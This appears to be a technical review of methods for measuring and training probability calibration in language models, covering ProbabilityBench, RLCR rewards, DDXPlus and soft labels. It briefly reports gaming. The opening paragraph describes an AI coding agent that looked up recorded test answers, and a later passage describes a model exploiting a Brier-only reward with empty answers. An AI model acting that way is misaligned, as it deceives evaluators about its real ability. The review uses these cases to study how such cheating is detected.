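Exact probabilities can also expose cheating. Dai and colleagues had Luna, working as a coding agent, write programs that predict outcomes from memos. In one condition, Luna could also access the recorded answers for the test memos, and many of its programs looked them up. One such program in the credit world matched all 500 recorded outcomes.

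The researchers then calculated expected accuracy, which scores each prediction by its true probability of being right instead of checking it against the recorded outcome. The program's expected accuracy was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that a perfect forecaster could reach. Copying the recorded outcomes lowers expected accuracy. For example, 10% of the invented companies with a visible buffer of 1 default. A program that copies the outcomes predicts "default" for only the companies in this group that defaulted, but each of these predictions would have just a 10% chance of being right if someone drew the outcome again.

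In CapBencher, another 2026 project, Dai and colleagues put a known limit on expected accuracy for ordinary questions by recording one of several valid answers at random. If each question has two valid answers and a coin toss decides which one to record, a model that hasn't seen the recorded answers will match at most half of them on average. A model that scores 80% has probably seen them. CapBencher is therefore useful for detecting leaked answers. It is less useful for testing probabilities, because the uncertainty comes from a lottery with known odds, which doesn't test whether a model can tell a 12% risk from a 30% one.

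### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate Bayes error and calibration from recorded labels, but on real data they can't compare the estimates with the true values. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) uses an indirect test. If a share ρ of yes-or-no labels is replaced with coin tosses, a Bayes error of e becomes (1 − ρ)e + ρ/2, and a good estimator should follow this change. But e itself is unknown, and Ushio and colleagues explain that we can only place it between zero and the error rate of an existing classifier. Dai and colleagues add that even this upper limit fails if the classifier has overfitted the test set.

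With ProbabilityBench, the researchers could check two estimators directly. Both compare each case with its nearest neighbours, the cases with the most similar visible facts. If a neighbour is practically identical, its label works like a second independent label. For the simpler estimator, the rate d at which neighbours' labels disagree gives a range for the Bayes error:

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ d.

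In the invented example with the buffer visible, two companies with the same buffer have different outcomes 13.5% of the time. The range is 7.3% to 13.5%, which includes the true value of 7.5%. But if the nearest neighbour is similar only in irrelevant details, such as the number of employees, it is effectively a random company, and the disagreement rate rises to about 40%. The range is then 27.5% to 40%, far above the true value.

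The same thing happened in ProbabilityBench. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially when the memos showed all eight factors. The estimates improved only slowly as the sample grew, and removing the irrelevant facts did not fully solve the problem. Someone who relied on these estimates would think models had less room to improve than they do.

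Dai and colleagues also tested a measure of multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every one of a fixed collection of groups that may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea to protect groups of people from discrimination by a predictor that is accurate only on average. The error is the largest value, over all groups and confidence bins, of

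| share of cases in this group and bin × average of (p* − q) among them |.

In the earlier loan example, the constant forecast of 0.3 has an ECE of zero but a multicalibration error of 0.5 × |0.1 − 0.3| = 0.10 on the safer half of the loans.

On real data, researchers have to use recorded labels in place of p*. Random variation in the labels then moves every average away from zero, and the measured error is the largest of these deviations. The peer-review world has 54 groups and ten bins, which gives up to 540 averages. Even the exact probabilities, whose true multicalibration error is zero, had a positive measured error at every sample size, so a positive error doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Large differences were still visible, with a constant prediction of the overall rate scoring clearly worse than a simple trained classifier.

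One remedy is to compare the result with what a perfect predictor would get by chance. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) does this for ECE by drawing artificial labels with a model's own confidences as the true probabilities, computing the ECE, and averaging it over 200 repetitions. If the model's actual ECE is close to this average, there is no evidence of miscalibration.

Another test used k-snapshots. A k-snapshot is the share of positives among k labels for the same input, and these shares vary much more than the true probabilities when k is small. In the credit world, the researchers fitted a predictor to snapshots of two labels. Its average distance was 0.017 from the actual distribution of snapshots but 0.144 from the distribution of true probabilities. A researcher who had only the snapshots would see the small error and might conclude that the predictor was nearly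 perfect. The gap narrowed as the number of labels per input grew from 1 to 50.

### When the prompt contains the probabilities or the rule

ProbabilityBench hides the rule and its probabilities from the model, whereas older benchmarks with exact answers usually put them in the prompt and so test calculation. *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) introduced BLInD, whose problems describe between two and ten linked events. In one problem, event G has a 40% probability of being true, and event P has a 22% probability if G is true and 87% if G is false. The probability of P is 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.61, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of this.

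GPT-4, given worked examples, solved 29% of the problems by reasoning step by step and 98% by writing code for a program that computes probabilities. Wrong answers were usually far off, so the difficulty was in carrying out the calculation. These results are now mainly of historical interest. *QUITE* (2024) poses similar problems in more varied language.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) falls between BLInD and ProbabilityBench. Its prompts contain 50 labelled cases for each value of the relevant feature, and the share of positives exactly equals the intended probability. A model can recover that probability by counting, whereas the 25 random memos in ProbabilityBench leave the rule uncertain.

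TypedBench states each task's rule in the prompt. For example, a support ticket gets priority points for the urgency of the problem, one more if the customer is angry, and another if they have an enterprise account. A ticket from an angry enterprise customer who wants to change an email address gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Seven generators produce such items for tickets, phishing emails, system logs and other tasks. The rule determines every answer, so the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, as in the SALT benchmark.

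Sharma and colleagues found that Jev applied the rules well but was underconfident, so using its probabilities to set ticket priorities led to worse decisions. Suppose the penalty per level is twice as large for setting a priority too low as for setting it too high. Choosing the next level up then reduces the expected penalty whenever that level's probability is above one third. Following this rule with Jev's probabilities gave a total penalty of 2,300 units per 10,000 tickets, compared with 1,080 for taking its top answer, because most of the tickets the rule moved up already had the right priority.

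One variation creates intermediate probabilities by removing the line about the customer's account, so that two priority levels fit equally well. Jev still gave its preferred level an average probability of 0.89. Kev, a family of open decision models, divided its probability between the two.

### Decision models and known distributions

Jev looks well calibrated on ordinary datasets. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 over 279,925 multiple-choice answers. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, measured an ECE of 0.053 on 10,938 questions, lower than for any generative model they tested.

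Duan and colleagues then wrote 100 questions, each with known probabilities for its four answers. Jev chose the most likely answer every time, but gave it an average probability of 89% when the true average was 36%. Four open generative models that reasoned step by step were within half a percentage point of the true probability on average, so the questions were not hard for a model that could do the arithmetic.

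These results are compatible with the underconfidence in TypedBench. If a model gives its top answer about 90% in every case, it is underconfident when a rule settles the answer and overconfident when chance decides it. No single temperature correction can fix both, because the rule-based cases need more extreme probabilities and the chance-based cases need less extreme ones. Most questions in ordinary datasets have one right answer, so ECE on those datasets shows little about how a model handles chance.

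The form of the question also affects a model's error. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tests Jev on 92 problems with known probabilities, some of which state the probability in the prompt. Jev's average error was 0.08 when the question asked for a yes or no, but 0.24 when it offered "True" and "False" as options.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, show how the answer format can change a decision. In one of their 1,000 simulated cases, the true probability of an event was 0.694. Jev gave 0.84 in the yes-or-no format and 0.97 in the two-option format. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for passing the case to someone else, software should answer only when the probability is at least 0.90. It would therefore pass the case on at 0.84 and answer "yes" at 0.97, with an expected penalty of 0.306. Switching formats changed Jev's action in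 32.8% of the 1,000 cases.

Without the true probability, one would know only that the two answers differ by 0.13, so their average error is at least half that, 0.065. The actual average error is 0.21. Over all the cases, disagreement between formats accounted for between 11% and 52% of the error, depending on the model. Coherence and accuracy also ranked models differently. The sum of Kev's probabilities for an event and its opposite was off from 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev, but Kev was closer to the true distribution when the question listed all the possible categories. This is direct evidence that coherence checks like those of Matta and colleagues can't replace a comparison with p*.

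In the broadest comparison, *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision systems on simple tasks such as drawing a coloured token from a bag of known contents. They counted a decision as wrong if the system's probability and the true probability fell on opposite sides of a threshold, and used five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. A rule that ignored the text and gave every option the same probability was wrong 13.9% of the time. Three systems were wrong more often than this in both formats.

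OpenAI's decision model gpt-6-luna was wrong in 0.1% of cases with yes-or-no questions but in 16.5% with multiple-choice questions. Another system was more accurate with one format in its first run and with the other in a second run about 11 days later, although the model's name stayed the same.

On multiple-choice questions about the bags, Jev 1.13 had an average error of 0.210, and Jev 1.14 had 0.037. Chen and Li's results are for version 1.13, so they may overstate the problem for anyone using the newer version.

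### The price of exactness

Simulated tasks have practical advantages over the other sources of true probabilities. Researchers can generate new cases at no cost, the probabilities have no sampling error, and a model can't have read the answers in advance. But their text is much less natural than that of real documents. ProbabilityBench memos contain ready-made judgments such as "weak cash generation", so a high score doesn't show that a model could reach such judgments from a company's accounts.

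Templates can also limit variety. The phishing generator in TypedBench produces only about 590 texts that differ in more than their numbers. Sharma and colleagues discarded 3,930 of 6,000 training emails because they matched a test email, and a small classifier trained on the rest answered every question correctly. This shows that the questions are solvable, but also that a model can solve them without being able to handle real emails.

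Dai and colleagues suggest having language models write more varied memos. Checking that these memos still meet both conditions for preserving p* is difficult. A program can confirm that a fixed phrase is present, but it is much harder to show that free prose gives no hint about a hidden factor.

Results on one kind of text may not hold for another. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) set a confidence threshold for Jev on English requests so that 95% of the answers above it should be right. The same threshold met this target in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Another decision model missed a target set on clean text when the text contained ordinary typing errors.

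The rules are also invented. In the credit world, 21% of companies default within a year, far more than among most real companies. A model with accurate knowledge of real defaults could start with probabilities that are too low and lose points. The 25 examples are meant to correct this but can do so only partly. ProbabilityBench therefore measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar world and reports its uncertainty about it, but not whether the model gives good probabilities for real borrowers.

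Each new world also takes a lot of manual work to build. For the existing three, the researchers chose the factors, their probabilities and the dependencies between them, wrote the rule and the phrases, and verified that hiding each factor raises the Bayes error. They hope to automate parts of this process. All three worlds have yes-or-no outcomes, and a world with open-ended answers would be harder to build.

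Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether lessons from exact tasks carry over, because they also tested their 13 systems on ChaosNLI. They tried to correct multiple-choice probabilities by asking a yes-or-no question about each option and dividing the resulting probabilities by their sum. This reduced the error of ten systems on the bags of tokens and increased it for none, but on ChaosNLI it increased the error of five of those ten. The tests have different targets, which are the probability of an outcome for the bags and the share of annotators who chose a label for ChaosNLI. A temperature correction fitted to labelled ChaosNLI questions reduced the error of all 13 systems.

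## Training for calibration with right-or-wrong labels

A model can learn to state calibrated confidences from an ordinary answer key, without true probabilities, which are hard to obtain. This works because a proper scoring rule gives the best average score for stating the true probability, even when every label is 0 or 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Beyond Binary Rewards* to design a training method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

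In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually set the reward to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that this reward measures accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule, so one should expect the trained model to be overconfident.

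### The RLCR reward

With RLCR, the model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty:

R = a − (q − a)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

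p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (p − q)².

The second term disappears when q = p, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating its true chance of being right. At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 0.95 gives about 0.24. A different answer with only a 30% chance of being right would give at most 0.09 on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Computing the reward does not require knowing p.

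Damani and colleagues note that a finished answer is either right or wrong, so p can only describe the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information. In practice, p is a frequency. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states that this kind of reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals the share of right answers among all answers given that same confidence.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the other half. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, its best option is to give a confidence of 0.6 on every question, for an average Brier penalty of 0.24. If it learns to tell them apart, the penalty falls to 0.15. The training therefore rewards better probabilities for individual questions, to the extent that the model can detect which ones it is likely to get wrong.

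The reward needs both parts. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it soon produced empty or trivial answers, with zero accuracy and a perfect ECE.

Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss can cause the same failure. The expected reward is then p minus the entropy, which is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a higher reward than a real attempt. In a small test on predicting random draws, a model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the Brier version predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. The log-loss version did not have this problem on real questions, but it was slightly less accurate than RLCR.

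### Accuracy and calibration after training

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave it eight paragraphs with each question, including both, one or neither of the relevant ones, so the model often lacked information it needed. They tested it on 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets.

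| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and removed most of the measured calibration error on HotpotQA. Its ECE on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21. In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%), while ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67.

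The classifier in the table is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA and better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78. So the right-or-wrong labels seem to matter more than the training method, although RLCR needs only one model and did better on unfamiliar datasets.

The improvement came more from the reward than from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09. The gain was smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, where RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23.

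Reinforcement learning is useful here because the model has to write its answer and confidence as text. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that if a model instead outputs a probability for every option and the label is known, it can be trained directly on the scoring rule, which leads to the same optimum with less noise.

### The chance of matching the record

In the derivation, p is the chance that the model's answer matches the answer key. When the key omits valid answers, this differs from the chance that the answer is right. In CapBencher, for example, the key contains one of several valid answers, chosen at random. The reward then trains a model that always answers correctly to report only its chance of matching the key, which is 33% when there are three valid answers.

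Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact string match, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. A model trained on those grades learns to lower its confidence to account for the chance that its wording won't match.

A single confidence also doesn't show how likely each of the other possible answers is. A doctor who hears "pneumonia, 60%" would want to know whether the remaining 40% is mostly tuberculosis or spread over ten minor conditions. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR by having the model write three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of answers that appear in a recorded set of correct ones, minus the average squared error of the three confidences.

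Qwen3-8B was trained on three datasets: medical cases from DDXPlus, HotpotQA questions with one or both relevant paragraphs missing, and short Python tasks from MBPP, where any program that passes the tests is correct. The baseline was three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

| Dataset | Trained to give | Correct answers per set of three | First answer correct | ECE of first answer |
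|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The paper's formula for the third column divides by three, but its table labels the values as counts. The values above 1 can't be shares. For the single-answer model, the "first answer" is one of its separate responses.

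Models trained to give sets of answers produced more correct answers on all three datasets, but on DDXPlus their first answer was right less often. On HotpotQA calibration got worse, because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower. Puri and colleagues attribute the inflated totals to a tendency learned in earlier training that reinforcement learning did not overcome.

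### What a DDXPlus diagnosis list records

DDXPlus looks like a good source of true probabilities, because it lists several possible diseases for each patient and gives each one a number. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, created about 1.3 million artificial patients in two stages:

1. A program drew a patient's age, sex and recent travel, then one of 49 diseases, then symptoms and medical history that fit the disease. It used a company's medical database, built from over 20,000 papers.
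2. The researchers gave all the patient's symptoms to the same company's rule-based diagnostic software. It returned a list of possible diseases with scores, which they rescaled to add up to 1.

The numbers are therefore the software's scores, not the frequencies of diseases in the simulation. One could in principle calculate those frequencies from the first stage, as ProbabilityBench did for its worlds. In one published example, the program simulated a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, but the software ranked that disease last of seven, with a score of 0.060, behind unstable angina at 0.262.

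The researchers also discarded every patient whose simulated disease was missing from the list. Even the simulated frequencies differ from those of real patients, because they raised the rates of rare diseases to at least 10% and capped those of common diseases at 100%.

Puri and colleagues did not use the scores. Their reward depends only on whether a diagnosis is on the list, so angina and the collapsed lung would count equally for this patient. They say that several of the listed diagnoses can be correct at once, but *CLIMB* (2026), a later benchmark built partly from the same data, explains that these are alternative explanations, not several confirmed diseases.

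In one of the paper's examples, a man has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the trained model answers pulmonary embolism (0.45), pneumonia (0.35) and tuberculosis (0.20). These confidences would be sensible for three competing explanations, but pneumonia and tuberculosis are both on the software's list of nine diagnoses, so the reward is highest when the model gives each a confidence of 1. Tuberculosis gets the largest penalty, (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. The low ECE on DDXPlus therefore shows that the model can predict how often its first answer will be on the list, not how often patients have the disease.

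### An additional penalty for overconfidence

RLCR models remain overconfident on unfamiliar questions. To reduce this overconfidence, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also asks the model how confident it is that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is right, the method subtracts 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences from the RLCR reward. If the answer is wrong, it subtracts 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

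The models were trained on mathematics and then tested on six benchmarks of other kinds. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method had an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and an accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 46.0%. With Qwen3-8B, its ECE was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

With the additional terms, the reward is no longer proper. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.57 in the answer and 0.46 in the reasoning. This bias is small, but it lowers confidence on every question, which helps when a model is overconfident overall. The term for wrong answers also accounts for the better calibration. ECE on the unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.15 with that term alone and 0.21 with only the term for right answers.

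### Replacing labels with a calibrated model

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting a model's confidences without labels. The method assumes that a second, usually weaker model is already calibrated, and adjusts the stronger model's outputs without retraining it.

In one example, a strong model forecasts whether an investment will double. It gives a 10% chance on half the occasions and 70% on the other half, an average of 40%. A reference model always forecasts 50%. If the reference is calibrated, the investment doubles half the time, so the strong model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest correction that brings their average to 50% raises them to 20% and 80%. This lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01 for any true frequencies in the two halves that average 50%.

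But we can't tell from the correction whether the strong model was right to separate the two halves. If the true frequency is 50% in both, each new forecast is still off by 30 percentage points. Kong and colleagues prove that improvement can be guaranteed only when no set of outcomes could make both models calibrated.

The experiments used an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters as the strong model and its base model as the reference. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the method reduced ECE from 0.127 to 0.035 and the Brier score from 0.136 to 0.124. Temperature scaling, which uses labels, had a slightly higher ECE (0.043) but a better Brier score (0.114). For Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced ECE only from 0.253 to 0.134, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.036.

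No reference model is perfectly calibrated, but Kong and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the contradiction between the models is large enough compared with the reference's own error. Anyone who doesn't already know the size of that error would need some labelled questions to measure it. Kong and colleagues also used recorded labels to score the results.

### Better averages or better individual probabilities

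A model can improve its calibration by lowering its confidence everywhere until the average matches its success rate, or by learning which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The RLCR reward encourages both, but ECE does not distinguish them, since even a model that always gives the same confidence can reach zero ECE. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but never uses it to decide which method is better. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that ECE can also fall during training simply because accuracy rises.

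The Brier score improves in both ways, so it needs a reference point, which can be a constant forecast, as in the census tests. If a model is right with frequency A, always giving A as the confidence scores A(1 − A). Only a score below this shows that the confidences carry information about individual answers. The table applies this check to published results. The Big-Math problems come from Lee and Lee's tests, which included another training method, Behavioral Calibration.

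| Test and method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DDXPlus, RLCR with one answer | 0.02 | not reported | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DDXPlus, RLCR with three answers | 0.01 | not reported | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Big-Math, Behavioral Calibration | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
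| Big-Math, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Big-Math, RL-ARC | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the Brier score by 0.16, but giving every answer the same confidence would have achieved most of that reduction. The two DDXPlus models have an ECE close to zero, yet their Brier scores are at most about 0.01 better than a constant confidence would get. On Big-Math, Behavioral Calibration has the same ECE as RLCR, even though its confidences rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

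AUROC is the most useful of the usual metrics for separating the two kinds of improvement because, as *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes, recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences can't raise it. The increase from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA is therefore good evidence that RLCR taught the model something about individual answers. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the improvement from RLCR to RL-ARC looks like a better average for Qwen2.5-7B, because its AUROC stayed at 0.54. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so some of its improvement was in telling right answers from wrong ones.

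Lee and Lee ran a more direct check by shuffling RL-ARC's confidences at random among the questions, which keeps their overall distribution but removes any link to particular answers. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, shuffling raised ECE only from 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.50 for ordinary training, and raised the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. On these figures, a flatter distribution explains about nine tenths of the gain, though Lee and Lee correctly conclude that it can't explain all of it. Even the shuffled confidences had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR's.

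A model that learns to report its average success rate in training can be underconfident on easier tests. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 90% of the time after either ordinary training or RLCR, but its ECE was 0.10 after ordinary training and 0.24 after RLCR. If nearly all of the RLCR error is underconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 0.66, the same as its success rate on Big-Math, its training dataset. Damani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an ordinarily trained model looked well calibrated on easy common-sense questions because it was always 85% to 100% confident.

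Brier scores from two trained models are also hard to compare, because the unavoidable loss cancels only when both models predict the same events. Here each model predicts the success of its own answers. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each question has an unavoidable loss of 0.09, against 0.24 for one with a 60% chance. The separate classifier avoids this problem because it scores the same answers as the ordinarily trained model. The gap between its Brier score of 0.22 and the 0.37 for the model's stated confidence is a fair measure of how much closer the classifier came to the true chances of success.

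None of these metrics shows how much better the confidences could be. An AUROC of 0.54 might mean that a model misses clear signs of its own errors, but a perfect forecaster could also score 0.54 if the true chance of a correct answer hardly differed between questions.

Damani and colleagues reported only accuracy, Brier score and ECE for their small test on random draws, but they could have measured the remaining error because they wrote the program that produced the draws. Each prompt showed up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, and the model had to predict the next one. If every such distribution was equally likely, the exact chance of another 1 after the draws 1, 1, 0 is (2 + 1)/(3 + 5) = 0.375. A model that assigned this a probability of 0.25 would have a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats for that prompt.

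## Training on known distributions

The training methods described so far give a model one right-or-wrong grade per answer. Some datasets record how often people chose each answer, and a model can learn those frequencies directly. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much this helps and how many labels per question are needed. The experiments used the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, which have 100 human labels per question.

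### Soft labels and label smoothing

Kohli trained DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter model that classifies text, on 2,179 questions and tested it on 467 others. The main comparison was between three kinds of training target:

- **Hard labels** put 100% on the majority answer.
- **Label smoothing** takes a fixed share α of the probability and spreads it evenly over all the answers. With three answers and α = 0.3, the majority answer gets 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each.
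- **Soft labels** are the shares of the 100 annotators who chose each answer.

Label smoothing is an important control because it needs no extra annotation. If the model only has to become less confident, smoothing should work as well as training on labels from 100 annotators. But smoothing ignores how much people disagreed on each question, so a question that split them 98–1–1 and one that split them 51–49–0 both get a target of 80–10–10.

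Kohli correlated the entropy of the model's predictions with the entropy of the human labels to see whether the model had learned which questions people disagree on.

| Training target | Accuracy | ECE against majority | KL from human shares | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
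| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing with α = 0.2 achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence without using the real label distributions. But none of the five levels Kohli tried raised the entropy correlation above 0.489, and the model learned which questions were ambiguous only when it was trained on the real distributions.

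Heavy smoothing (α = 0.5) did better than soft labels on the most ambiguous third of the questions, with a KL divergence of 0.143 compared with 0.167. On the clearest third it did worse, with 0.265 compared with 0.121.

The usual calibration test would rank the models in the wrong order. ECE against the majority answer was 0.036 with hard labels and 0.098 with soft labels. Soft labels scored worse for the same reason that an oracle reporting the exact human shares scored badly on this test. When Kohli compared the models' probabilities with the human shares instead, the calibration error was 0.090 with hard labels and 0.031 with soft labels.

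The same people labelled the training and test questions, which may have given the soft-label model an advantage, so Kohli also trained on the labels of 80 annotators and tested against the other 20. Training on soft labels still gave an entropy correlation of 0.577, compared with 0.417 for the best smoothing. The gap was larger for RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* reports a similar benefit on three image and text datasets, where soft labels lowered KL divergence from the annotators' distribution by 32% on average.

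### How many annotators a training question needs

Kohli then repeated the training with random subsets of the 100 labels. The percentages in the table are shares of the total improvement from hard labels to soft labels from 100 annotators.

| Labels per training question | KL from human shares | Improvement | Entropy correlation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label (majority) | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
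| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

The match with human shares levelled off at about 10 annotators, while ranking questions by uncertainty required 20 to 50. Kohli argues that this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the less popular answers. For example, if people split 70–30 on a question, three random annotators will all agree 37% of the time, making the question look completely clear.

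A simple correction makes small samples more useful. Kohli added a third of a vote to each answer before calculating the shares, so that no answer had a probability of zero. With ten labels per question, this reduced KL divergence to 0.137, almost the same as with 100 uncorrected labels, but with three labels it made hardly any difference.

The Dawid–Skene method, another common way to process crowd labels, does harm here because it assumes that every item has one true label. It estimates how often each annotator gets that label wrong. Kohli applied it to the DICES safety ratings, in which about 100 people judged each of 350 conversations. For 98% of the conversations, it gave one answer a probability above 99%. With ten ratings per conversation, the KL divergence from the full set of ratings was 4.29 for Dawid–Skene and 0.32 for the raw shares. Projects that publish only labels cleaned this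 way therefore discard the information that soft-label training uses.

These experiments come closest to measuring how much the shortage of label distributions hurts performance, because they vary only the number of labels per training question and always test against 100 labels per question. Reducing the labels per training question from 100 to 10 raised KL divergence by 0.009 and lowered the entropy correlation by 0.044. At ChaosNLI's rate of about 5 cents per label, annotating the training questions would cost about $1,100 with 10 labels each and $10,900 with 100.

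The evidence has several limits. DeBERTa is tiny compared with current language models, and Kohli leaves text-generating models to future work. Wu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model matched annotators much better after training on their distribution, but that result doesn't show how many annotators were needed. Nearly all of Kohli's results also come from one task. On 990 DICES conversations with two possible labels, using three raters gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in correlation. This pattern matches the main test's, but Kohli calls the DICES test exploratory because it differed from the main one in six ways.

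Kohli also used 100 labels per question on a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. A project with only ten labels per question for both training and validation might gain less. The hard labels were majority votes of 100 people. Kohli did not test hard labels from one randomly chosen annotator per question, which is what many real datasets contain.

### Learning a distribution from single labels

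A single label can teach a model about a distribution if it comes from a randomly chosen annotator instead of a majority vote. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give a short proof. Suppose a share pₖ of annotators choose answer k and the model gives it probability qₖ. If we draw one annotator's label at random, the expected log loss is

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ,

which is exactly the loss for training on the soft label. Majority voting changes the target because it turns a 60–40 split into 100–0.

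The researchers tested this with an image classifier trained on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10H. One version used the full distribution of labels for each image, and another used a new label drawn from that distribution for each pass through the data. Their log losses against the human distributions were almost equal, at 0.510 and 0.505, while training on majority votes gave 0.728. When the researchers shuffled the distributions among the images, accuracy fell to 12%, about chance level for ten categories.

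The proof concerns averages over many draws, so it doesn't mean that one stored label per image is as good as fifty. With a new label at every pass, the loss was 0.503. When the researchers kept the same label for 50 passes, so that each image had only four draws over the whole training run, the loss rose to 0.669. A network that sees the same label repeatedly can memorise it, even if it is unusual. In a larger dataset, similar images with different labels could make up for this.

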